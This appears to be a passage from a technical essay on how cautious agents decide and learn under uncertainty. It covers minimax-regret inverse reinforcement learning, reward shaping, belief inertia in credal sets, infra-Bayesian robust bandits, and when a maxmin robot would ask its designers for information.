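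In earlier work, Lazzati and Metelli kept the regret finite by limiting every reward to between −1 and 1. They now object that it isn't clear what bias this particular limit introduces. Widening all the ranges together would be harmless, but widening only one can change what the learner does. If the reward in the new state can be anything from −10 to 1 and the old rewards stay between −1 and 1, moving there can lead to a long-run regret of up to 11 a step and staying to at most 2, so the learner stays. If the new state's range is instead −1 to 10, which fits the demonstrations equally well, the figures are reversed and the learner moves.

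One answer is to minimise average regret instead of the largest regret. The best achievable score under each reward function doesn't depend on what the learner does, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected reward. The learner only has to plan with the average reward function, called the centroid, but it needs a prior to compute that average.

A uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others, even though it looks neutral. Suppose there are two states. In state 1 the agent can stay or move to state 2, where it has two actions that both keep it there. If the agent cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present, only the rewards for staying in state 1 and for the two actions in state 2 matter. "Stay, and take the first action if ever in state 2" is optimal only if staying has the highest reward and the first action has the next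 highest, which is one of six equally likely orders. "Move, then take the first action" needs only the first action to have the highest reward, which happens in two of the six. So before the learner has seen any data, the second policy is twice as likely to be optimal as the first.

Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with a uniform distribution over a different set of reward functions. They limit both the value of each state (the total reward an optimal agent expects from there on) and the shortfall from taking an action other than the best one. This makes every policy the expert might demonstrate equally probable beforehand. Averaging to get the centroid cancels positive and negative state values, and leaves each action the expert rejected below the demonstrated one by half the largest shortfall allowed. After shifting and rescaling, the demonstrated action gets a reward of 1 in each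 state the expert visited and the other actions get 0. In a state the expert never visited, each of the A available actions is best in an equal share of the reward functions, so each gets 1/A.

The size of the limits no longer affects the answer, because only one reward function is left and its zero and unit don't affect its ranking. The shape of the limits still matters. They treat gains and losses symmetrically and are the same for every state. A learner with five actions gives 0.2 to every action in an unvisited state, whether that state is a lawn or a pool of lava. Builders who thought an unvisited state could be disastrous but not especially good would choose asymmetric limits and get a different centroid. The prior is also neutral only in the environment where the expert acted, and may favour some policies in the environment where the learner has to act.

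Under one standard model of experts who sometimes choose worse actions, the centroid gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. The learner estimates this probability from the demonstrations, and the user has to make a second choice, a minimum probability, so that the learner never takes the logarithm of zero. With a minimum of 0.01, every action in an unvisited state gets a reward of −4.6, and with 0.0001 it gets −9.2. A lower minimum therefore makes the learner more strongly avoid states the expert never visited. In small grid worlds, Lazzati and Metelli's learners mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them, even though those actions now moved them in the opposite direction.

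### Removing differences that cannot affect behaviour

Two reward functions can give identical rankings without differing by a constant or a factor. Reward shaping, a common way to speed up learning, gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for moving to a state with higher potential and penalises it for moving to one with lower potential. Over a whole history, each state's potential Φ is added once and subtracted once, except that of the starting state s₀, which is only subtracted. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

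Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the sets used in worst-case planning contain many reward functions that differ only in this way. Such a set normally contains everything within some distance of a base reward, measured in a way that counts shaping as a real difference. Their method replaces each group of equivalent reward functions with the member that is smallest by the same measure, before the adversary looks for the worst case.

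They prove that shaping doesn't change any policy's worst-case score if Φ(s₀) is zero, because every total then stays the same. Shaping under this condition can't remove the extra 20 from reward 2, since that would change both options' totals. Worst-case scores therefore still depend on the reward functions having a common zero.

Removing such constants as well would change the agent's choices. For example, suppose an agent acts once and has two actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues use a similar pair to illustrate redundancy, since only the difference between the two rewards affects the ranking. They mention two ways to choose one reward function to represent all those with the same difference: setting the reward for action 2 to zero, or centring the two rewards on zero. If nothing after the action counts, maxmin gives the following results.

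| Set of rewards | What maxmin recommends |
|---|---|
| Original | anything, since every policy has a worst case of 0 |
| Action 2 set to zero | always action 2 |
| Centred on zero | a fair coin toss |

In a longer task, the condition on Φ(s₀) prevents this, because later rewards must offset any change in the rewards for leaving the first state. Without that condition, the choice of representative would determine what the agent did.

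So the benefit lies in the search for the worst case. In principle an adversary gains nothing by moving between equivalent reward functions, but it works from noisy estimates and so drifts among them anyway. In a small grid world, Liu and colleagues found that this drift made up a substantial part of the ordinary adversary's movement, and that removing it gave the agent a much better worst-case score. In eight other tasks, including simulated walking, two Atari games and a robot hand, training with their method always scored higher than the same training without it. They then put the removed shaping back a quarter at a time in a walking task with disturbed rewards. The score fell at every stage, from −188 to −260, which is good evidence that the improvement comes from removing the redundancy.

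The reported average improvements, 17.6% and 39.0% for two kinds of reward set, come from averaging raw scores across tasks, even though the tasks' rewards have no common unit. A task with scores in the thousands therefore counts for far more than one with scores near −5. Averaging each task's percentage improvement instead gives about 18% and 34%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover reward functions that differ by a positive factor. Every candidate is a variation on one base reward, and the designers have to say, in the base reward's unit, how far the true reward might be from it. In the grid world, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and the limit on the total size of the errors was 5. If the designers had set the goal's reward to 100 and scaled the others to match, the same limit would have allowed for almost no error.

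For one of the sets used in the larger tasks, planning against the worst reward is the same as maximising the base reward plus λ times a bonus for acting unpredictably. If λ = 1 and the agent makes a single choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, it picks the better action with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. If the designers express the same preference as rewards of 2 and 0, the probability rises to about 88%.

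## Whether an agent that assumes the worst can still learn

A common scale lets the robot find the worst reward in its set, but the robot will stay just as cautious unless evidence can shrink the set. It has no evidence about lava, but some sets never shrink even when the evidence is plentiful and clear.

### Belief inertia

Suppose the robot starts with the vacuous set over "harmless" and "forbidden", so p, the probability of "forbidden", can be anything from 0 to 1. A designer then tells it that the terrain is harmless. Designers occasionally misspeak, so let this statement be 50 times as probable if the terrain is harmless as if it is forbidden. Bayes' rule divides the odds of "forbidden" by 50. A prior of 0.5 falls to about 0.02, but a prior of 0.999 falls only to 0.95, and a prior of 1 doesn't change. The posteriors still cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and would even after a hundred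 more assurances, so a maxmin robot keeps going around the terrain.

Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back at least to a 1980 book by Levi. The robot can overcome it only with evidence that is impossible under one of the hypotheses. For example, if designers never misspoke, the assurance would eliminate the prior of 1 and move every other prior to 0. Changing the update rule doesn't always help. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the geometric rule, another standard way to update sets of probabilities, has the same problem however strong the data are.

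A set of priors can fail to learn even without the extreme priors, 0 and 1. Bradley shows this in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* with a coin of unknown bias and the set of all Beta priors. Each prior in this set responds to evidence, but the set as a whole never learns. Suppose 90% of the tosses land heads. The table gives the probability of heads on the next toss under three of the priors.

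| Prior | After 100 tosses | After 1,000 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| Beta(1, 8,999) | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.826 |
| Beta(1, 899,999) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.090 |

Each prior's prediction eventually gets close to 0.9, but after any number of tosses the set still contains priors whose predictions have hardly moved. The predicted probabilities for the next toss therefore still range from 0 to 1.

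The vacuous set over sequences of tosses is worse still, because it includes priors under which seeing a head makes another head less likely. Bradley describes a prior under which heads and tails are equally probable on each of two tosses, but the tosses match with probability ε. If ε is 0.01, seeing a head on the first toss lowers the probability of a head on the second from 0.5 to 0.01. Bradley concludes that an agent can't expect to learn if its set accommodates inductive sceptics.

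### What the remedies put back

This didn't trouble Walley, who thought a vacuous set was a trivial model of a trivial state of mind and recommended nearly vacuous sets instead. His imprecise Dirichlet model limits the priors' weight relative to the data by fixing the number s of imaginary observations. With s = 2, the range for the coin after 100 tosses is 0.882 to 0.902. The philosopher Susanna Rinard would go further and rule out the vacuous set as a legitimate state of belief, so builders would have to use something else.

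*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) has an example with three rival hypotheses. The set contains three priors, each giving a different hypothesis 0.9 and the other two 0.05. Suppose some evidence is ten times as probable under the first hypothesis as under either of the others. The probability range for the first hypothesis then moves from 0.05–0.9 to 0.34–0.99. If the builders had used 0.999 and 0.0005 instead, the same evidence would have raised the lower end only to 0.005. Both sets express near-ignorance, and the builders can't use the evidence to choose between them.

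Another remedy, which the encyclopedia credits to ideas of Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, changes the update rule. The agent discards any prior that gave the evidence a very low probability compared with the other priors. The details are still unsettled, but a simple version works like this. If the robot's prior for "forbidden" is p, the designer's assurance had a probability proportional to

1 − p + p/50

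This probability is highest at p = 0. Suppose the robot keeps a prior only if that prior gave the assurance at least c times this maximum. With c = 0.1, the largest posterior is about 0.18 and a maxmin robot goes round, but with c = 0.5 it is about 0.02 and the robot drives across. A second, independent assurance lowers the largest posterior under c = 0.1 to 0.004, so the choice of c soon stops mattering. If the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the robot rightly discards no priors.

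The linguist Lassiter would replace sets of priors with a hierarchical prior, because sets rule out even simple cases of learning from total ignorance. He accepts that this requires some arbitrary decisions, so his proposal may not satisfy someone who adopted sets to avoid them.

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder raises this point against Joyce, who accepts inertia about the coin as a consequence of respecting the evidence. Joyce holds that the set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence, but when an agent has little evidence, nearly every prior is compatible with it. Vallinder concludes that inertia would affect almost all of the agent's beliefs from the start. People do rule out some probabilities. For example, 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 too high for the proposition that a friend who loves spicy food will eat an extraordinarily hot curry tonight.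 But identifying which known chances exclude those numbers is much harder.

Vallinder thinks defenders of sets can escape the problem by admitting that the choice of the initial set is largely subjective, but this removes much of their advantage over someone with a single subjective prior. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma. The robot's builders keep some of the advantage, because they can choose s or c without having an opinion about this terrain, and enough evidence will outweigh whatever they choose.

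### When repeated updates settle

*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies what happens when an agent repeatedly updates a credal set. It proves that an update rule has at least one fixed point, a set that the rule leaves unchanged, if the underlying space is compact and small changes to the set before an update cause only small changes afterwards. The existence of a fixed point doesn't show that the agent can learn, because the vacuous set over the robot's two hypotheses is a fixed point of Bayesian updating, which is another way to describe belief inertia.

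The proof that every starting set of priors converges to the same fixed point requires an update rule that brings any two sets closer together. One application is a neural-network method that combines several priors with several likelihoods and updates every pair by Bayes' rule. This application must exclude priors that put all their weight on one parameter value, because Bayes' rule never changes those.

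Their illustration uses three normal priors for an unknown mean, centred on 2, 3 and −2, with variances of 1, 2 and 2. The data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After ten observations that average zero, the three posterior means are 0.18, 0.14 and −0.10. So an agent with a few moderate priors learns quickly. A set containing every normal prior with a variance of 1, wherever its centre, would still allow any posterior mean.

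The convergence result for the neural-network method can't be right as stated. It requires only that the likelihood stay between two positive bounds. A likelihood that is the same for every parameter value meets this condition, but it leaves every prior unchanged, so two different sets of priors never get closer. The robot's evidence about lava is like this. The result must also assume that the evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses.

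Caprio and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the same evidence at every step, which they admit seldom happens. Their version for varying evidence takes the most pessimistic case at each step and needs much stronger assumptions. They leave for future work rules that discard members below a threshold, such as the cutoff c above. With a threshold, a small change in the set can cause a large change in the update, and they give an example of a rule with such a jump that has no fixed point.

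### An easier target

Infra-Bayesian agents approach learning differently. Instead of starting from every possible probability distribution and waiting for the set to shrink, they start from a class of laws, each definite enough to be useful if it is true. The standard for success also changes. If V(π, Λ) is the value of policy π in the worst case that law Λ allows, then

regret(π, Λ) = max over π′ of V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ)

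A class of laws is learnable if, given a long enough lifetime, the agent can make its average regret per step as small as it likes under every law in the class. Some classes aren't learnable. If the agent's first action leads permanently to either high or low reward, and the agent can't know which action leads to which, no policy does well under both possibilities. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory handles traps like this well.

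When the agent repeats the same kind of choice for T rounds, its regret is

R_T = T × V* − E[total reward]

where V* is the best worst-case reward per round under the true law. The agent is competing with someone who knows the law but not what the world will do within it.

For example, suppose a slot machine has two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. Under the true law, arm 1 pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Arm 2 has the better worst case, so V* is 0.4. Now suppose arm 1 in fact pays with probability 0.7 in every round, and arm 2 with probability 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 2 earns 0.4 a round on average and has no regret by this measure, although it could have earned 0.7 by pulling arm 1.

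Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret. One reason to accept it is that the usual target can be impossible to achieve. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* cites a family of problems in which an agent's regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. Regret against the worst-case value avoids this result.

An agent with the easier target can still take advantage of a world that is better than the worst case. Suppose the class also contains the law "arm 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.6". That law is also true in the example, and its worst-case value is 0.6, so an agent with low regret under every law in the class must get an average reward of about 0.6 per round. The agent can therefore learn that the world is better than the first law guarantees, but only if its builders included a law with a higher guarantee.

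In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi explains why a simple learner succeeds at repeated choices like these. It plays whichever arm has the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. If the law guarantees 0.4 for arm 2, arm 2's average will eventually be at least about 0.4. An adversary can make another arm look better for a while, but the agent keeps playing that arm only while its average stays above arm 2's, so the agent still gets about 0.4 or more.

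### Learning in robust bandits

A bandit, named after the one-armed bandit slot machine, is a repeated choice of this kind. In a robust bandit, the adversary's options for each arm form a credal set. The agent knows what each outcome is worth, but not the true credal sets.

Kosoy gives the example of setting a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. An agent can learn the total from experience but not the split, so it looks for settings that keep waiting times down even under the worst split.

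Each hypothesis here is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. For a class of problems with this structure, the regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, total regret is about ten times as large, and regret per round is about a tenth as large. The agent never has to learn what determines the split. The restriction to linear equations matters, because there are strong negative results for some simple problems with other convex sets.

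*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, covers much more general sets. Its main tool is a number that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it can't tell the relevant hypotheses apart. If this number shrinks fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and the agent can make good enough estimates, its regret per round goes to zero. If the number shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can keep total regret over T rounds below T^a for any fixed a < 1.

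Good estimates are harder to define here than in the classical case. Suppose the true law is that an arm yields at least 0.7, the arm really yields 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the law, but the reward is lower than predicted every time. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis and an added pessimistic bettor that would profit whenever the market overestimated the reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same, so no bettor can keep profiting and the overestimates have to stay small.

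For linear robust bandits, their bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, where Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. They also treat tasks with several steps. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is at most about

H × √(S³AT)

where the best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. Over a million episodes, the part that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, however, so it shows that the data are sufficient without giving a practical way to use them.

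*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner for certain linear robust bandits that runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball, and the set of solutions to the law's equations must never be close to tangent to the outcome ball. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and no learner can do better than √T on those, so the rate is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

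A simpler learner in the same paper shows how the method works. It keeps a region containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently considers possible.

1. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, the learner picks that arm, because it knows nothing about it. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst outcome within the region is best.
2. It plays the arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
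3. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

The region starts small, so the learner is optimistic about which outcomes are possible and assumes the worst only among the outcomes it already believes in. It does well if this optimism is justified. Otherwise it is soon surprised, but only about log n surprises can occur. The regret is about n + T/√n, or about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3). The learner may never discover some outcomes that the law allows, but the adversary never uses them, so missing them does no harm.

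Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small extensions of their setting are NP-hard, so these extensions probably have no fast learning algorithm. Their setting seems close to the limit of what is feasible. A cautious agent can therefore learn in principle and sometimes in practice, but the robot's builders would have to express what they know in a narrow form.

### An infra-Bayesian agent at the slot machines

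Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures, which are the corners of the full set. At each step it follows the candidate policy with the highest lower expectation, then updates every a-measure on what it observes. With only one a-measure, its results in four ordinary two-armed bandits matched a Bayesian agent's, as they should.

They then tested the agent on the machine with intervals of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, with an unknown mechanism setting new probabilities every round. It always pulled arm 2. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and some of them pulled arm 1. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also have pulled arm 2. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian needs a prior and that a bad prior can lead to worse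 choices. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything in this test. It would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards, since the mechanism might lower arm 1's probability in the next round.

A third experiment does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. These are the results for agents that always took the action they rated highest:

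| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Regret here is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knows the true world. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. One such pull then adds 9.6 to regret on average, and one pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once and then avoided it. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times, probably until a catastrophe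 changed its beliefs.

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It had learned which arm paid more and used that knowledge to avoid it. Since the worse arm pays the same in safe and risky worlds, pulling it gave the agent no evidence about which kind of world it was in. Similarly, the robot that always goes around harmless terrain gets no evidence that the terrain is harmless.

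The test used a badly wrong prior, 0.01 when the true share was 0.99. By the same arithmetic, a Bayesian who gives "risky" a probability of q values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other arm at 0.3, so it avoids the higher-reward arm whenever q is above 0.04. A prior of 0.5 would therefore have protected it about as well as Knightian uncertainty did, and would have given up the same reward in safe worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't need a value for q, but its design still involved choosing which of its two uncertainties to treat as Knightian, and that choice decided the outcome.

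Aryal and colleagues also ran a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10 and an imperfect predictor. The agent followed the best policy, taking one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and two boxes when it was less accurate. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The implementation handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

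### Good luck that no law explains

Matolcsi's main concern is what an agent does when the world fits none of its laws closely. Low regret limits how badly an agent can do in the worst case that a law allows, but it doesn't prevent foolish behaviour in situations that a worst-case adversary would never create. He imagines an agent that has learned only that a hot stove burns. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. Sunshine and a coin together are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so it concludes that this can't be a trick. It has no plan for such a case and might touch the stove to celebrate.

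His more careful example uses square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1, such as 6 and 10 but not 12. Each round, the world produces a good or a bad event, and a bad event gives the agent a loss of 3. The agent also chooses between a sensible action, which adds no loss, and a silly one, which adds a loss of 1. Its actions don't affect the events. The example considers a policy that always takes the silly action if bad events come on exactly the square-free rounds, and otherwise takes the sensible one.

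About 61% of whole numbers are square-free. If the agent's only law is that anything can happen, an adversary has two ways to hurt it:

- causing a bad event every round, which costs the agent 3 a round;
- following the square-free pattern, which costs the agent 3 × 0.61 + 1, or about 2.8 a round.

The adversary prefers the first, so the flaw in the policy adds nothing to its regret. If the real world follows the square-free pattern, the agent does the silly thing every round but still loses less than the 3 a round that its guarantee allows. The guarantee therefore still holds when the agent has good luck, but it is then too weak to rule out behavior that nobody would want.

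Adding a better law to the class solves this case. Under this law, every fourth and every ninth round is good and the others are unrestricted. An adversary bound by it can cause bad events in at most two thirds of rounds, so a sensible agent loses 2 a round. The adversary now benefits from following the square-free pattern, because the flawed policy then loses 2.8 a round. That is a regret of 0.8 a round, so an agent that learns this class can't have the flaw.

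The law doesn't describe the square-free numbers exactly, but it comes close enough. A classical agent whose hypotheses are simple machines with finitely many states lacks this protection, because all its hypotheses make the pattern so improbable that a flaw there barely lowers its expected reward. This is the best argument for infra-Bayesian learning in Matolcsi's post. It depends on the class containing a law close to how the world actually behaves, and he doesn't know how detailed the laws would have to be.

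One proposed repair is to add laws that limit bad luck in general, such as a law that the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most x, for many values of x. An agent with these laws could attribute the sunshine and the coin to a limit on the adversary and would still avoid the stove. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can write such laws, because an average has to be taken over some period. If the period is fixed at, say, a thousand rounds, the world may alternate between longer and longer stretches of good and bad luck, like the coin with its lengthening runs, and eventually break every such law.

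If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on how long the agent will live. But learnability means that regret shrinks as lifetimes grow while the laws stay the same. Matolcsi shows what goes wrong when laws can depend on the agent's lifespan, using the example of a stove that burns the agent for half its life and afterwards turns things to gold. The agent can test this law only by spending half its life getting burned, however long it lives.

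A Bayesian with a good prior may not need the repair. Matolcsi reports that Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's simplicity prior learns to predict the zeros when every second bit is 0, even if none of its hypotheses is true. He didn't know whether this still holds when the predictable bits are only probably 0, or when the agent acts as well as predicts. Solomonoff's prior can't be computed, so the result doesn't give anyone an agent they could run.

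## Whether a cautious agent would ask its designers

A robot that always avoids unfamiliar terrain learns nothing about it from experience, but it could ask a designer. Whether it asks depends on how it values an answer before receiving it.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a single prior never expects to lose by getting free information before it acts. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof as a comparison of two averages. Suppose the information will reveal which of several results E₁, E₂ and so on is true. Without it, the agent has to choose one act A for all of them, and the best it can expect is

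max over A of Σ P(Eₖ) E[U(A) | Eₖ]

With the information, it can choose the best act for each result, and it expects

Σ P(Eₖ) max over A of E[U(A) | Eₖ]

An average of maximums can't be lower than the maximum of the averages. It is higher if some result would change the agent's choice.

In the two-route example, a free and reliable answer lets the robot collect 10 on the short route if the terrain is harmless and 6 on the long route if it is forbidden. If p is the probability that the terrain is forbidden, the robot's expected reward with an answer is 10 − 4p. Without one, it is the larger of 6 and 10 − 100p. The answer therefore adds 96p when p is below 0.04 and 4 − 4p when it is above. If asking reduces the reward by 1, the second team's robot, with p = 0.10, asks because the answer adds 3.6. For the first team's robot, with p = 0.01, the answer would add only 0.96, so its single prior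 makes it too confident to ask and it drives across.

The theorem assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility. It also assumes that the information doesn't change how good the outcomes are, so it doesn't cover cases like learning the end of a novel while still reading it. The result holds on average over the possible answers, so a particular answer can still be bad news.

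Assistants built on language models already use rules of this kind. The household robot in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses its whole belief about the user's preferences to estimate how well it would do if it acted now, and compares this with how well it would do after the answers it predicts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a rule under which the agent asks when the expected information gain outweighs the burden of the interaction. But information gain can be a poor measure of how much an answer adds to expected reward. For the robot, the answer is most informative at p = 0.5, where it gives one bit and adds 2 to expected reward, while at p = 0.04 it gives only a quarter of a bit but adds 3.84.

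### When an observation widens the set

Good's result can fail for an agent with a set of priors. The philosopher Roger White described the best-known case in 2010. Jack knows whether a statement S is true, but Mark has no idea. Jack paints over a fair coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes the true one of "S" and "not S" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then tosses the coin where Mark can see it.

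Before the toss, Mark's probability for heads is exactly 0.5. Let x be his prior probability for S. "S" lands face up if S is true and the coin lands heads, or if S is false and it lands tails, so

P(heads | "S" is up) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

If "not S" lands face up, the probability of heads is 1 − x. Suppose x runs from 0.1 to 0.8 across Mark's credal set. His probability for heads then spreads from 0.5 to 0.1–0.8 if he sees "S", and to 0.2–0.9 if he sees "not S". With a vacuous set, it spreads to 0–1 either way. Statisticians call this dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision and notes that it conflicts with Good's result.

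White took the case as evidence against sets of priors. If Mark knows that he will soon have a range of 0 to 1 for heads whatever he sees, it seems he should have that range already, which is absurd for a coin he knows to be fair. James Joyce replied that the two results lead to different states of belief, which he called "complementary" (quoted in Topey 2012, *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*). A committee member who gives S a probability of 0.8 becomes confident of heads on seeing "S" and doubtful on seeing "not S", while a member who gives it 0.1 does the opposite. Each member still expects, on average, to give heads a probability of 0.5.

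Topey objects that the two states differ in what Mark believes about the link between S and heads, which is separate from how confident he is of heads. He also argues that Joyce has to say that Mark's initial attitude to S differs from his attitude to "not S", although Mark knows nothing about either. A defender of sets can probably accept this, since a member of the set that assigns 0.8 to S assigns 0.2 to "not S", even if the two have the same range of probabilities across the set.

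Joyce's reply defends Mark's beliefs, but a maxmin agent acts on the lowest expected value in its range, so the widening harms its decisions. In an example that Bradley and Steele use, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and the agent can bet on drawing a black marble from it, winning 3 or losing 1. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet's expected value is 1. If someone first tells the agent which urn the coin picked, the bet's lowest expected value drops to −1, because that urn might contain no black marbles. The agent will then refuse the bet, whichever urn was picked. Because it foresees this, it would pay any amount below 1 not to be told.

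Each committee member would want to know which urn is being used if that member alone could decide how to bet. But the members disagree about which urn is the good one, and they know that the committee will respond by refusing to bet. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid information, though it can permit this. They accept that permissiveness, as they do for Elga's two bets. Designers might want a rule that requires the agent to listen, because one that merely permits it leaves the decision to whatever they use to break deadlocks.

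A robot could have the same problem with an adviser whose reliability it doesn't know. Suppose every prior in its set puts p at 0.03, and the probability that the adviser is right about the terrain could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

| | Range of p | Lower expectation of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 0.03 | 7 |
| After "harmless" | 0.003 to 0.044 | 5.6 |
| After "forbidden" | 0.020 to 0.218 | −11.8 |

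Without advice, a maxmin robot drives across and expects 7. After either answer from its designers, it goes round and gets 6, so it would give up as much as 1 to avoid asking them.

The harm comes from reconsidering the plan after hearing the adviser. A robot that planned in advance to drive across whatever the adviser said, and kept to the plan, would lose nothing by listening. The infra-Bayesian update has the same effect as keeping to the plan, because it includes the reward the plan would have received if the adviser had given the other answer. An agent that updates this way never needs to give up reward to avoid information, but it may not be willing to give up reward to get it.

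### The price of a question

Suppose the robot can ask a designer who always knows the answer and then take the right route, but asking reduces its reward by 1. Asking is worth 9 if the terrain is harmless and 5 if it is forbidden, or 9 − 4p on average. If b is the largest p in the robot's set, a maxmin robot compares 9 − 4b for asking with 6 for the long route and 10 − 100b for the short one. It asks when b is between 1/96 (about 0.0104) and 0.75.

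With the vacuous set, b is 1. Asking is then worth 5 and the long route 6, so the robot takes the long route and never asks. In the worst case, the designer says "forbidden", and the robot takes the long route anyway but loses 1 by asking. A Bayesian robot with p = 0.5 expects 7 from asking and 6 from the long route, so it asks.

With the vacuous set, any penalty for asking, however small, stops the robot from asking, no matter how useful the answer could be. A robot that expects to make the trip a thousand times could gain nearly 4,000 from one answer, but in the worst case the terrain is forbidden, and the robot gains nothing and loses 1 by asking. If b were 0.99 instead, the robot would ask as soon as it expected to make more than 25 trips.

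The decision rule matters as much as the set:

| Values of p in the set | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | asks | asks | asks |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | asks | asks | permits asking or the short route |
| 0 to 1 | takes the long route | asks | permits all three |

A robot that uses minimax regret asks even with the vacuous set. Taking the long route could leave it 4 short of the best available total, if the terrain turns out to be harmless, and taking the short route could leave it 96 short, if the terrain is forbidden. Asking leaves it at most 1 short, which is the amount deducted for the question. Minimax regret counts the reward the robot misses by not learning that the terrain is harmless, whereas maxmin ignores it. The difference between the rules' choices depends partly on where the zeros of the reward functions lie. If the builders added 2 to every total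 under the reward function that forbids the terrain, the worst total for asking would be 7 and the worst for the long route 6, so the maxmin robot would ask too.

Like the maxmin robot with the vacuous set, an infra-Bayesian robot with a single law that leaves the reward open would see no point in using resources to study human values. With a prior over laws, it can see a reason to ask. If the open law has weight w and a law with p = 0.01 has the rest, the robot acts as if p were 0.01 + 0.99w, and it asks whenever w is between about 0.0004 and 0.75. That range is a much easier target for its builders than the threshold of 0.03 that decided its route when it couldn't ask.

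All this assumes that the designer's answers are right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a robot and its human supervisor as players in a signalling game. If the human is rational and the robot is uncertain what the human wants, deferring is always optimal. If the human sometimes errs, deferring is never optimal for a robot that is certain what the human wants, and it is optimal for an uncertain robot only if the expected gain is large enough. In the two-route example with p = 0.5, asking is worth 7 − 50e to the Bayesian if the designer is wrong with probability e, so an error rate of 2% removes the reason to ask.

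### A pessimist with a mentor

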